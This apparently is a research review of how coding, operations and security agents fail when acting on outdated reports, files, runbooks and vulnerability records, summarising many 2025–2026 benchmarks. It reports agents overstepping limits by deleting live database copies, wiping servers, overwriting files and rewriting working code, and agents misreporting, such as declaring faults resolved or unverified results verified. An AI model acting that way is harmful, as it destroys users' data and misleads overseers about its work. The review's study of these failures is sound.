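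Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the bias to training. Coding models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving tasks. Nearly all of those tasks require a change, so the models have little opportunity to learn that an empty patch can be correct. This explanation is plausible and fits the effect of the prompts, but FixedBench measured only behaviour, without training any models or comparing models with known differences in training. The prompts' effect also fits a simpler explanation, in which the agent treats a bug report as a request for a fix and assumes the sender checked that the bug still exists. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one partly on tasks with nothing to fix, and compare them.

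### How many real reports are outdated?

FixedBench contains only stale reports, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. In *IssueLighter*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 520 recent reports from users of pandas, scikit-learn and mypy, three popular Python projects. They judged 257 of them invalid, based on the maintainers' responses. In 97 of these, the user had misunderstood how the software was supposed to behave. Only 13 described a problem that a later version had already fixed.

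That is probably an underestimate for agents that work through a backlog. Ran and colleagues left out 68 duplicate reports, some of which may have concerned bugs with a known fix. They also judged each report as of when the user filed it, and a report that waits for months has more time to become outdated. Even so, false premises of some kind were about as common as true ones, so checking only whether someone has already fixed the bug would miss most invalid reports.

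The IssueLighter agent judges whether a report is valid but does not write patches. For a bug, it first tries to reproduce the problem in the version the user had. If it succeeds, it tries again in the latest version. If the bug appears only in the user's version, the report is out of date. If the bug appears in both, the agent looks for other reasons to reject the report, such as a fault in third-party software. The order matters because testing only the latest version can't distinguish an outdated report from one that was never right.

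With GPT-5, now an old model, IssueLighter judged 96.2% of 442 reports correctly. The same model reached 78.5% when it only read the text and the list of reasons for rejection. It reached 76.5% when it could run commands but had neither the list nor the prescribed steps, so access to tools did not help by itself. As with the prompts in FixedBench, the agent also needed to be told what to look for and what each result would mean. Each full check took about two minutes and cost 4.5 cents. Accuracy may be lower on other projects, because Ran and colleagues drew up the list from the same reports they tested it on.

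### Do newer models do better?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included reports of bugs that were already absent in *Knowing When to Stop*, a benchmark of obstacles to coding work. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than the models in FixedBench. To pass, an agent had to submit an empty patch and state that the reported bug was not there. Evidence counted as sufficient only if the agent had successfully run code related to the bug before its first edit; passing unrelated tests was not enough.

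Each model attempted each task twice, once with an extra tool for handing the problem to a human. When something in the environment blocked the work, such as a file the agent could not write to, the tool raised the share of correct responses by 35.4 percentage points. When the bug was absent, the gain was only 0.7 points and not significant. The tool's instructions may explain the difference, because they told agents to use it for infrastructure problems they couldn't solve, and a missing bug is not one, whereas Abstain or Fix named the exact situation. Lack of evidence doesn't explain it, since agents had gathered sufficient evidence in both runs in 643 of 812 pairs.

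Many projects have an instruction file, called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the harness gives the agent at the start of every session. These files also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studies this related problem with still newer models. It describes how the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, while a skill file went on telling agents for 13 days that the dashboard used version 18.

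Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might ask for progress messages to use `print` when the code used `logging`. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in Codex each added a feature to every project twice. They followed the file in 90.1% of their 720 choices between the two conventions and the code in 4.2%.

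Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, while Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

One sentence in the user's instruction file largely reversed this by telling the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped. Xu and Wu's explanation is that agents receive the file as an instruction but the code as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation, but Xu and Wu did not test it by changing how the agent received the file or the code.

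It is also debatable whether following the file was a mistake. A team may write a new convention into the file before updating the old code, and within the project this can look exactly like a stale file. The added sentence would then make the agent continue the practice the team wants to end. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file, not the code, was outdated, so their results show the sentence's benefit but not this drawback.

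### Outdated code snippets

An agent can also get outdated code from a search index that nobody has refreshed. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 functions from five Python projects. The signature of each function, meaning the list of arguments it accepts, had changed. A model had to complete a short piece of code that called one of these functions, using whatever snippet the researchers supplied. The prompt did not indicate whether the snippet was current. The table shows how many of the 17 completions used the outdated signature.

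| Snippet supplied | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated version | 15 | 13 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Both versions | 4 | 5 |

With no snippet, each model got only one call right, but the wrong calls matched neither version. The outdated snippet therefore led to a specific and plausible error rather than just leaving the model uninformed. In 22 of the 28 outdated completions, the model left out an argument the current function requires. When the model had both versions, their order did not change the totals.

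The outdated snippets were only one commit (one saved change) behind the current code, so even a recent snippet can be wrong. But both models are small and old, and neither could open the current file or run a test, as a coding agent normally can. A missing argument is also fairly easy to catch, since Python reports an error as soon as the call runs. The results show how an outdated snippet can affect a model that has no other information about the code, but not how often this happens to agents.

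### Code that is current but inactive

Refreshing the index would not help with code that is up to date but not in use. Large systems often contain two implementations of the same function and choose between them with a feature flag, a setting that switches a path through the code on or off. Developers use flags to release a new version gradually and to return to the old one quickly if something goes wrong. Both versions may have passing tests. Since the flag's value can differ from one deployment (a running installation of the software) to another, an agent may not be able to tell from the code alone which version customers are using.

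*When Relevant Code Is Wrong* (Assunção and Periyathambi, 2026) gives an example modelled on a real case at a large online marketplace. An application supplies a trust score for each merchant. The older version uses REST and the newer one uses GraphQL, two ways for programs to request data from each other. The US deployment moved to GraphQL. The European deployment also moved, but later went back to REST. In the Asia-Pacific deployment, GraphQL is on for some users, and the records do not show which.

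Suppose an agent has to change how the score works in Europe. A search for "merchant trust score" returns both versions, and the GraphQL code looks like the better guide because it is newer. A change to that code would be right for the US, but it could pass all its tests and have no effect on any European customer.

Their system, CASE, therefore judges each item *a* (such as a piece of code, a test or a record of an earlier change) for a particular deployment *d* and time *t*:

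$$V(a \mid d,t) = \begin{cases} \text{valid} & \text{if } E_t \models \pi_a(d) \\ \text{invalid} & \text{if } E_t \models \neg\pi_a(d) \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here π<sub>a</sub>(d) stands for the preconditions under which the item applies to the deployment, and E<sub>t</sub> is the dated evidence from flag settings, deployment records and the like. The symbol ⊨ means that the evidence is enough to establish the condition. For the trust score, the rule gives:

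| Deployment | REST code | GraphQL code |
|---|---|---|
| US | Invalid | Valid |
| Europe | Valid | Invalid |
| Asia-Pacific | Unknown | Unknown |

Some evidence is too weak to support a definite value. A recorded flag setting can show that a version is active for certain users, but a version's absence from the production logs does not show that it is inactive, because logs may cover only a sample of requests. CASE also keeps invalid items and passes them to the agent as history, because an agent working on the European deployment may need to know why the team abandoned GraphQL there.

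Assunção and Periyathambi tried CASE on a small invented version of the application, with 15 items and six tasks. For each task, a keyword search supplied up to eight candidates. Recall is the share of applicable candidates that a method offered the agent as usable, averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Incompatible items offered as usable | Unknown items offered as usable | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
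| Similarity search | 16 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Similarity search, last 180 days only | 6 | 5 | 0.43 |
| CASE | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| CASE without flag settings | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Filtering by date removed 10 of the 16 incompatible items but also lost more than half of the applicable ones. On the task about the European rollback, all four items it kept were incompatible. Without flag settings, CASE offered no incompatible items but could confirm hardly anything, so most of the applicable items became unknown.

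The perfect score for CASE is not evidence that it works in practice. Assunção and Periyathambi wrote the preconditions by hand, and the labels treated as correct follow the same rules as CASE, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. They also tested only the selection of items and had no agent write a patch, so it is still unknown whether better selection leads to better code.

Adding the raw configuration to the search results left all the scores the same as for search alone. This was inevitable because the scoring treated everything the search returned as usable. A capable agent might work out from the flag settings which version is active, in which case giving it those settings might achieve much of what CASE does.

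### When does an old test result still hold?

An agent's own edits can make its knowledge outdated within a single task. Suppose it changes a function, the function's test passes, and it later edits a helper that the function calls. The earlier pass no longer shows that the code works, even though the function and its test haven't changed. An agent can also make an edit in the wrong place if it relies on line numbers it read before the lines shifted.

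The problem is worse in long tasks, because the harness has to remove old material when the agent's log exceeds the model's input limit. If the agent later retrieves an old test failure without the record of the repair that followed, it may try to fix the same bug again. It would then be in the same situation as the agents in FixedBench, but with a stale report from its own memory.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, propose a memory system that checks for this. It stores each completed piece of work as a trace τ, together with the state of the project at the time and the files, functions and tests involved. It also records links between traces, such as that a repair corrected an earlier failure. Before a trace returns to the agent's input, it has to meet two conditions:

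$$\text{applies}(\tau; R, m) \iff \text{aligned}(\tau, R) \land \neg\,\text{superseded}(\tau, m)$$

*R* is the present state of the project and *m* is the present state of the task. A test result is aligned only if the test and all its recorded dependencies still match the project, so the change to the helper would rule out the earlier pass. A trace is superseded only if a recorded link shows that later work replaced it. Age alone does not make it superseded. If MemTrace cannot confirm that a trace is aligned, the agent has to read the file or run the test again.

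The software is stricter than this rule. According to the appendix, any change to the project closes all earlier test results, whichever files it affected. MemTrace compares the affected files only for records of code that the agent read or edited. Closing all test results is safe, and it avoids the harder problem of knowing everything that a test depends on, which is a version of McCarthy's qualification problem. However, the agent may repeat tests whose results still hold.

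Files often change after an agent stores information about them. Of 9,226 traces linked to particular files, 57.0% had at least one of those files change later in the same task. Not all of these traces became wrong, since a change to one part of a file may not affect an earlier observation about another part.

Xu and colleagues tested MemTrace with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two harnesses. The table compares MemTrace with the best alternative on each benchmark, which was either the harness's usual memory or a version that hides older tool outputs. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

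| Benchmark | Harness | Best alternative | MemTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | Codex | 35.4 | 56.6 |
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | mini-swe-agent | 48.7 | 66.4 |
| SWE-EVO (46 tasks) | Codex | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| SWE-EVO (46 tasks) | mini-swe-agent | 52.2 | 63.0 |

The gains on DeepSWE are large, while the 4.4-point gain on SWE-EVO in Codex amounts to two tasks. Storing old work did not by itself produce the gains on DeepSWE. With plain retrieval from the stored traces, the agent solved 32.1% of the tasks in Codex, slightly fewer than with the harness's usual memory. Adding links between traces raised this to 44.2%, and adding a map of how the project's files and functions relate raised it to 56.6%.

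No version of MemTrace removed only the applicability check, so the check's share of the gain is unknown. Links and maps also help an agent find its earlier work, which could explain much of the improvement even if every trace were still valid. In Codex, the average SWE-EVO task took 82 minutes with MemTrace and 30 with the usual memory, but in mini-swe-agent, MemTrace was faster on both benchmarks.

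## What happens when operations agents apply a known fix to a changed system?

An operations agent works on a system that people are already using, often while that system is failing, whereas a coding agent can usually test its edit before anyone depends on it. The operations agent may take its fix from a runbook or the record of a similar failure, and the system may have changed since either was written.

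### From alert to confirmed repair

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of operations agents, describes a typical incident, or unplanned disruption, in which a service becomes slow after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries to distinguish between possible causes, and proposes a remedy such as switching off the new feature. The proposal must pass several checks before the change is applied to a small part of the system, with automatic rollback if things get worse.

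An untested assumption can enter at every step. For this incident, the assumptions might be:

| Step | Possible assumption | Read that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert: monitoring reports slow responses | The service is still slow | Query the current response time |
| Diagnosis: the agent blames the release | Nothing else changed at about the same time | List recent changes to related services as well |
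| Known fix: a past incident suggests switching off the feature | The same switch still controls this code | Look up the current settings |
| Repair: the agent switches the feature off | The old code can handle data that the new code has written | Inspect the format of recent data |
| Confirmation: responses speed up | They will stay fast, and nothing else has broken | Keep measuring, and query the services that depend on this one |

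Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence that agents can help with reading and diagnosis, but much less complete evidence for agents that change a system's configuration.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that only gave advice, handling 232 tickets from real incidents over 17 weeks for a team of eight engineers. It ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, now a very old model. For each ticket, it searched the runbook first, then logs and past tickets, and posted its advice for an engineer to act on. In the second half of the study, it also compared its advice with what had solved the problem and suggested edits to the runbook.

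Some of the advice was relevant but not applicable. When a faulty, undocumented internal library caused an incident, the agent retrieved a loosely related runbook about dependency problems, which was little help. It also generalised from one service's runbook to another's, proposing a step to check a log file that the second service didn't have. A reviewer rejected the edit. D'Antonio and Xie don't report how often such errors occurred, and they had no comparison group. During the study the documentation grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000, but the system had no way to find outdated advice. Some participants suggested that the agent regularly audit the runbooks against the system's current behaviour.

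### Correct diagnosis, wrong repair

An agent can also understand a failure and still choose a fix that doesn't apply. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 302 incidents in a demonstration online shop. For each incident, a method received logs, measurements and other records from the time of the failure, and had to name the cause and choose an operation and its target.

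The strongest language models with retrieval named the faulty service in 91.4 to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8 to 60.3%. Even when a method correctly named both the service and the type of fault, its repair was invalid 39.5 to 62.0% of the time. For example, a method might correctly report that a service can't look up the addresses of other services, then restart that service instead of repairing the address lookup.

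This design separates wrong diagnosis from wrong repair, but it doesn't isolate failures caused by unchecked preconditions. The methods received their evidence in advance, so the results don't show whether an agent would have looked for it. Many of the invalid repairs also had a faulty structure, which is closer to poor execution than to a missed precondition.

### The computing centre case

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents gather their own evidence and make the repair. Its 12 tasks run on real or virtual servers, where the agent has full administrator rights and usually half an hour. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times.

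One task recreates a real incident at a university computing centre that shares research data through software called Pelican. After someone rebuilt a data server, its new identity did not match the record in a central registry, so clients could not get their data. A full repair has to correct that record, restore the services that depend on it and close the incident.

Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and stopped there, without checking the key records that the status summarised. They assumed that the approval covered the server's present key, which they could have tested by comparing that key with the registered one. Skipping this precondition check also led them to the wrong diagnosis, because the comparison would have revealed the cause, and they left the outdated record in place.

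Other agents corrected the keys but made a peer server unreachable, so clients still could not retrieve data. These agents may not have checked whether the peer depended on something they changed, or they may have known it did and made a mistake during the change. Gao and colleagues don't report how often these patterns occurred or show the commands the agents ran, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

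Many attempts passed 14 of the task's 15 checks but left behind a marker showing the incident as still open. Only one of 54 recorded checks for this marker passed, in an attempt where Grok 4.5 closed the incident completely. Leaving the marker is unfinished work rather than a false assumption about the system. If the instructions did not mention the marker, blaming the agent would also be unfair under Barres and colleagues' standard that an expected behaviour must be knowable.

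Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code did best on the benchmark, with a perfect result in 77.8% of attempts. Anthropic has since replaced it with Fable 5.2. All agents together passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up. The last figure comes from only two tasks, so it is weak evidence about operations work in general.

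### When a check or a repair destroys data

Inspecting a system before changing it is not always safe. In another InfraBench task, the agent must recover a database whose latest changes exist only in a separate log file. Opening the database with the usual tool can process that log and discard the pages needed for the recovery. Because opening the database can change it, even this step has a precondition, which is that a copy of the log exists. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt made this kind of mistake.

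Some other agents destroyed data as a shortcut in tasks with Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. They deleted a live copy or wiped a server to make it rejoin the group after a network fault. Wiping a server can be reasonable if its copy is damaged and the other copies are complete, but a network fault doesn't imply either condition. Gao and colleagues' audit flagged three destructive file commands among 16,511 recorded commands. These counts don't give a reliable rate, because logs were missing for some runs and the audit may not have reviewed every command. The audit also doesn't establish whether the agents had looked at the other copies first.

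A user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, lost files through a similar mistake. The user reported in July 2025 that the agent had moved files to a new folder without confirming that the folder existed. Listing the parent folder would have checked this. If the destination folder is missing, a move command can treat its name as a new name for the file, so each file moved there can overwrite the one before, which would explain the loss.

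### A fixed table of repairs

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in sustained operation and compared them with a program that applies standard repairs without any reasoning. In each run, about 60 faults arrived over an hour in a live application, followed by half an hour without new ones. On average, about six faults were active at a time. The benchmark removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent had repaired it. Every two minutes, the agent received all the alerts so far and had up to 110 seconds to work.

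For each fault *f* in the set *F*, *a<sub>f</sub>* is 1 if the agent matched the fault's alerts to an incident, *b<sub>f</sub>* is 1 if it named the right service and the faulty item, and *c<sub>f</sub>* is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Otherwise each is 0. The score is

$$\frac{100}{3\,|F|}\sum_{f \in F} a_f\,\bigl(1 + b_f\,(1 + c_f)\bigr).$$

An attempt at a forbidden operation would halve the score, but no method made one.

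The simple program, called Runbook, uses no language model. It follows a fixed table that assigns one action to each kind of alert, and it performs that action once per incident. Runbook returns a service to its previous version when errors are frequent, adds capacity when a service is unavailable and restarts a component that has failed. If the command succeeds, Runbook marks the incident as resolved on its next turn, without checking whether the service has recovered.

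The table compares it with some of the other methods. Tian and colleagues ran each of those with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

| Method | Model | Alerts matched | Fault located | Fault repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
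| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 23.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |

Runbook beat 17 of the 18 combinations of method and model. But its repairs earned no points, because it never did all three of matching, locating and repairing for the same fault. Only 4 of its 179 actions reached a faulty service whose fault was later repaired. Users also experienced 11% more errors and delays than when nobody intervened, but this is weak evidence of harm because each application had only one comparison run.

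Fixed rules were more useful for sorting alerts. Keep-agent uses them to group alerts into incidents, then asks a language model for the diagnosis and repair. The RAG method gives the model the same kind of evidence and the same prompt, but also leaves the grouping to the model. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent scored 41.3 and RAG scored 23.5. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Keep-agent scored 31.3 and RAG scored 8.2.

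When the agents acted, they usually chose a service that really was faulty but applied a remedy that didn't work. Runbook's table, for example, calls for a restart when a component is stuck waiting to start. If the cause is a release that names a software image that doesn't exist, the component will get stuck again, and the right remedy is to return to the previous version. Checking the component's recent events would normally reveal the cause.

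Tian and colleagues did not record whether agents had tested the conditions for each remedy, so a wrong remedy could mean that the agent skipped the check or misunderstood the cause. With Kimi K2.5, 46% of Keep-agent's actions and 47% of RAG's hit no service with an active fault. These actions are even harder to interpret, because the agent may have picked the wrong service or the fault may have ended before it acted. A query just before the action would show that the fault had ended but might not show that the agent had picked the wrong service, and the published figures combine the two mistakes.

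Some failures were clearly in execution. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark rejected. It found the correct fix only two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the fix to take effect.

Time pressure probably explains much of the low repair rate. A basic agent that alternated between reasoning and tool calls repaired 50.0% of faults in runs with five faults, 18.3% in runs with ten and 0.6% in the full test. The shorter runs also left each fault in place until the end, so the number of faults was not the only difference.

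### Correct repairs that still fail

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to an hour for each incident. The 20 tasks use three applications: an online shop, a business management system and a copy of the messaging service Slack. To pass, an agent must restore the service while traffic continues, make a repair that lasts (for example, through a restart), and change nothing outside its permitted scope.

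Ten models made 3,000 attempts, at every available level of reasoning effort. On average, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since replaced with 6.2 Astra, passed 59.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0%. Each task has a reference solution, so Fu and colleagues could compare the agent's changes with the ones it needed to make:

| Changes made | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the reference solution | 1,638 | 59.0% |
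| Part of it or none | 1,329 | 5.5% |

These counts are approximate, because the paper's main results contain 1,139 passing runs and its analysis of failures implies only 1,052.

Of the 672 runs that failed despite a complete fix, 340 failed only because the service had not recovered. Sometimes a backlog was still clearing when the agent reported success, but more often the agent had not repaired damage from the fault, such as duplicate records. Another 329 runs failed a safety check. In 145 of these, the agent had moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it had corrected the size of a connection pool but then raised it past its limit.

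The maintenance job is the closest of these to an unchecked precondition, because the change was right only if the new time was safe. But the agent could also have looked up the safe times and misread them, and the published counts don't distinguish the two. The counts also don't measure wrong diagnosis, because the benchmark does not grade what the agent thought the cause was. In tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the fix in 595 runs and declared the work complete in 549 of them. An agent in one of these runs may have missed another fault, or it may have found the fault and failed to repair it.

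Three of the tasks are close to a controlled comparison because they plant the same two faults, one in a connection pool and one in an access rule. Agents made the complete fix in 39.9% of runs on the first task, but in only 14.9% and 12.8% on the other two, whose names mention a "plausible pool" and a "pool of sixteen". Judging by the names, the wrong setting seems to have looked reasonable in these two, so agents had to compare it with the actual load to notice the problem. If so, this is the benchmark's clearest evidence of agents accepting a value without testing whether it suited the live system.

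Eight of the models had five effort settings. Their pass rate was 39.2% at the lowest setting and 43.8% at the highest, a difference that chance could explain, while the cost rose 2.3-fold. The tasks also differ in where the fault lies and how much access the agent has, but these differences largely coincide with the choice of application, so the effects can't be separated.

In an extra experiment, Fu and colleagues tested whether agents would notice that a repair had not lasted. An outside process put a database fault back about once a second, so no repair could hold. One combination of model and harness made 17 attempts and reported the fault as resolved in 11 of them. In each of those 11, the agent had made a test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned. Repeating the test over a few seconds would probably have revealed the problem.

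In the main test, agents that checked more after making a complete fix passed less often. Those that made nine or more reads after the fix passed 52.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for those that made fewer than five. This doesn't show that checking does harm, because an agent has more reason to keep looking when the service is still failing. Further changes are a more plausible cause of harm. Agents that changed nothing more after the complete fix passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that kept making changes.

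### Do records of past repairs help?

*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) tested whether an agent chooses better repairs as it collects experience. The agent worked on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many servers, and ran on the now outdated Claude Sonnet 4.6. After each incident, it recorded the cause, its actions and the outcome. Before handling a new incident, it received the most similar records, including those of failed repairs.

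The researchers planted three kinds of fault and ran each 20 times with retrieval and 20 times without, for 120 runs in total. In the runs without retrieval, a filter removed every record before the agent could read it, and everything else stayed the same. The score for each run was

$$0.2\,D + 0.3\,C + 0.3\,F + 0.2\,N,$$

where *D* stands for detecting the fault, *C* for naming its cause, *F* for fixing it and *N* for causing no new problem. Each is 1 for full success and 0 for failure, with partial credit for a nearly correct cause.

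| Fault | With retrieval | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing entry in a file of passwords and keys | 0.863 | 0.805 | +0.058 |
| Processor limit set too low | 0.682 | 0.592 | +0.091 |
| Faulty test of whether a service is ready | 0.858 | 0.889 | −0.032 |
| All three | 0.801 | 0.762 | +0.039 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and the overall gain of 3.9 points was not. The 19% improvement suggested by an earlier comparison of the agent's ordinary work mostly reflected how familiar the incidents were, because the agent could retrieve a useful record only if it had already seen a similar incident.

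A second experiment varied the number of records the search could choose from. For the missing entry, retrieval helped significantly even when the agent could draw on only the five nearest records, nearly all of which described the same problem. For the processor limit, retrieval lowered the score at every number tested. Most of the nearest records described applications that had run out of memory. These faults shared a general category and much of their vocabulary with the processor fault, but the remedy was to raise the memory limit. Odmark and colleagues report that the agent applied this remedy to the processor fault. The case resembles the look-alike tasks in COUNTERMEM, where a correction was valid but belonged to a different request.

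The harm is less certain than the explanation for it. None of the falls in score was statistically significant, and a repeat with 40 runs per condition found a difference of only −0.031, which was not significant either. Odmark and colleagues don't report how many runs used the wrong remedy. The score combines diagnosis and repair, so we can't tell from it whether the old records misled the agent about the cause or only about what to do. The study covers one agent on one cluster (a group of servers that Kubernetes manages together), and scores might have risen on a cluster with more records of processor faults.

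## What happens when security agents assume a known weakness or fix applies?

Operations agents mostly rely on their own organisation's records, but security agents also rely on public records written by people who have never seen the system the agent is working on. The best-known public catalogue gives each known software flaw a CVE identifier and describes the affected software. A listed flaw endangers a particular machine only if the machine runs an affected version, its settings let the faulty code run, and an attacker can reach that code.

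Suppose a scanner reports a flawed image library on the online shop's servers. The flaw may be in a function for a rare image format that the shop's software never uses. If an agent assumes the flaw applies, the shop may take its servers down for an unnecessary urgent upgrade. If the agent wrongly assumes the flaw doesn't apply, an attacker may get in.

The catalogue entry may leave out the decisive condition, as the March runbook did. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in libcurl, a widely used library for transferring data. An attacker can reach the faulty code only if the library was built with a particular Apple component. The catalogue's summary omits this condition, which appears only in the linked references.

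### How many reported flaws apply?

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell if a known flaw affects a project. Its 75 cases come from 35 popular open-source projects, and each involves a known flaw in a package the project used. Security experts judged that the flaw affected the project in only 22 cases. In 38 of the other 53, the project could not reach the faulty code. In the remaining 15, the project was unaffected because of settings, missing code or the environment. All the flaws had already prompted someone to propose a change, so the proportion that affect a project may differ for scanner alerts in general.

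The table compares two agents with two scanners, which mainly match package names and versions. The counts are calculated from the published rates, and the agents' counts are averages over three runs.

| Method | Affected cases found (of 22) | Unaffected cases wrongly flagged (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner | 17 | 45 |
| Trivy | 13 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 16 | 2 |

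Both agents did far better than the scanners, though newer versions have since replaced their models. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, but Opus more often treated harmless flaws as dangerous, while GPT-5.5 missed more of the dangerous ones. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right in 72.9% of cases, hardly better than the 70.7% it would have scored by always answering "not affected".

The experts judged each project by its code and default settings, but a company may run it with different settings. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a model that read only one file flagged weak encryption because the code listed a weak method as its fallback. An agent avoided this mistake by opening the settings file to see which method the program used.

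### Where do penetration tests fail?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three systems that use language models for this. PentestGPT proposes commands for a person to run, while PentestAgent and EnIGMA run their own. Each system attempted 20 tasks three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1, both now well out of date, for 360 runs across the three systems. In each run, the system received the CVE identifier of a known flaw and a goal, such as retrieving a certain file. The target always had that flaw.

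The systems reported success in 132 runs, but the researchers confirmed only 69. The best combination, PentestAgent with GPT-5.1, solved half of the tasks in at least one of its three attempts. For each of the 291 failed runs, the researchers identified the phase in which the main obstacle arose:

| Phase | What the system must do | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target discovery | Find the machine and the service it offers | 18 (6.2%) |
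| Attack-surface verification | Confirm which part of the service has the flaw | 114 (39.2%) |
| Precondition establishment | Obtain or confirm what the attempt requires, such as a login | 46 (15.8%) |
| Triggering | Make the flaw take effect | 102 (35.1%) |
| Result verification | Obtain proof of success | 11 (3.8%) |

The systems usually found the target, but had trouble applying general knowledge of the flaw to that particular installation.

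Yu and colleagues' precondition phase can include both failures where the system never checked a condition and failures where it recognised the condition but couldn't meet it, and they do not count the two separately. Their analysis of causes, in which a run can have several, gives some indication. In 56.4% of failed runs, the system assumed that a command, file or other resource was available when it wasn't. For example, PentestAgent passed a result to a program that was not installed. This is an unchecked precondition, although it often concerns the tester's own tools rather than the target. The share of failed runs with this error was lower for PentestGPT (27 to 29%) than for the other two systems (61 to 80%), probably because a person ran PentestGPT's commands.

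In 42.6% of failed runs, the system linked the flaw to the wrong component, entry point or precondition. Some of these errors came from false beliefs about the flaw. For example, EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 attributed a flaw in Zabbix, a monitoring program, to the database tool phpMyAdmin, and kept looking for phpMyAdmin on the target. Evidence against an assumption often didn't change what the system did. In 66.7% of failed runs, it repeated something that had already failed in the same run.

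Because every target had the flaw, the study can't show whether these systems would notice when a flaw was absent.

### What if the target gives misleading evidence?

A tester can also check a condition and get a false answer, since some defenders plant decoys for attackers. EnvTrustBench tests general-purpose agents with misleading evidence, and *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same for penetration testing. Five models running in Claude Code (GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2) attacked Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop for practice, in 225 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the agent saw the shop's real responses. In the other, a program between the agent and the shop altered certain responses after the shop had processed the request, so the flaw was present in both runs.

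The main measure is grounded verification:

$$G = E \times C \times S$$

*E* is 1 if the agent obtained direct evidence of the flaw, *C* is 1 if it concluded in its report that the flaw exists, and *S* is 1 if the recorded evidence supports that conclusion. Each is 0 otherwise. The table shows how often *G* was 1.

| Flaw | Alteration | Real responses | Altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop runs database commands hidden in its input (SQL injection) | Every matching response shows a failure or an empty result | 44.0% | 0.0% |
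| A customer can read another customer's basket | The first two such readings show the customer's own identity and an empty basket | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| A login token contains a scrambled form of the password | The first token lacks it | 84.0% | 58.7% |

Agents often recovered when checking again gave them a true answer. On the login token, GPT-5.5 fell from 11 successes in 15 to 3, while GLM-5.2 rose from 9 to 10. With SQL injection, the agents took a median of 14 more actions than with real responses but never recovered the proof. This test was much harder than the other two because the alteration never stopped. The true answer was available only through an unusual form of the request, so the failures partly reflect how well the test hid the evidence.

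Chen and colleagues do not give overall rates of false confirmation or wrongful dismissal. All three flaws were real, so an agent could not confirm a nonexistent flaw, but it could claim one without proof. In one SQL injection run, Qwen3.7-Max reported an inconclusive result as verified after a long series of failed attempts. Its claim was correct by luck, as was the agent's decision in Lin and colleagues' refund example.

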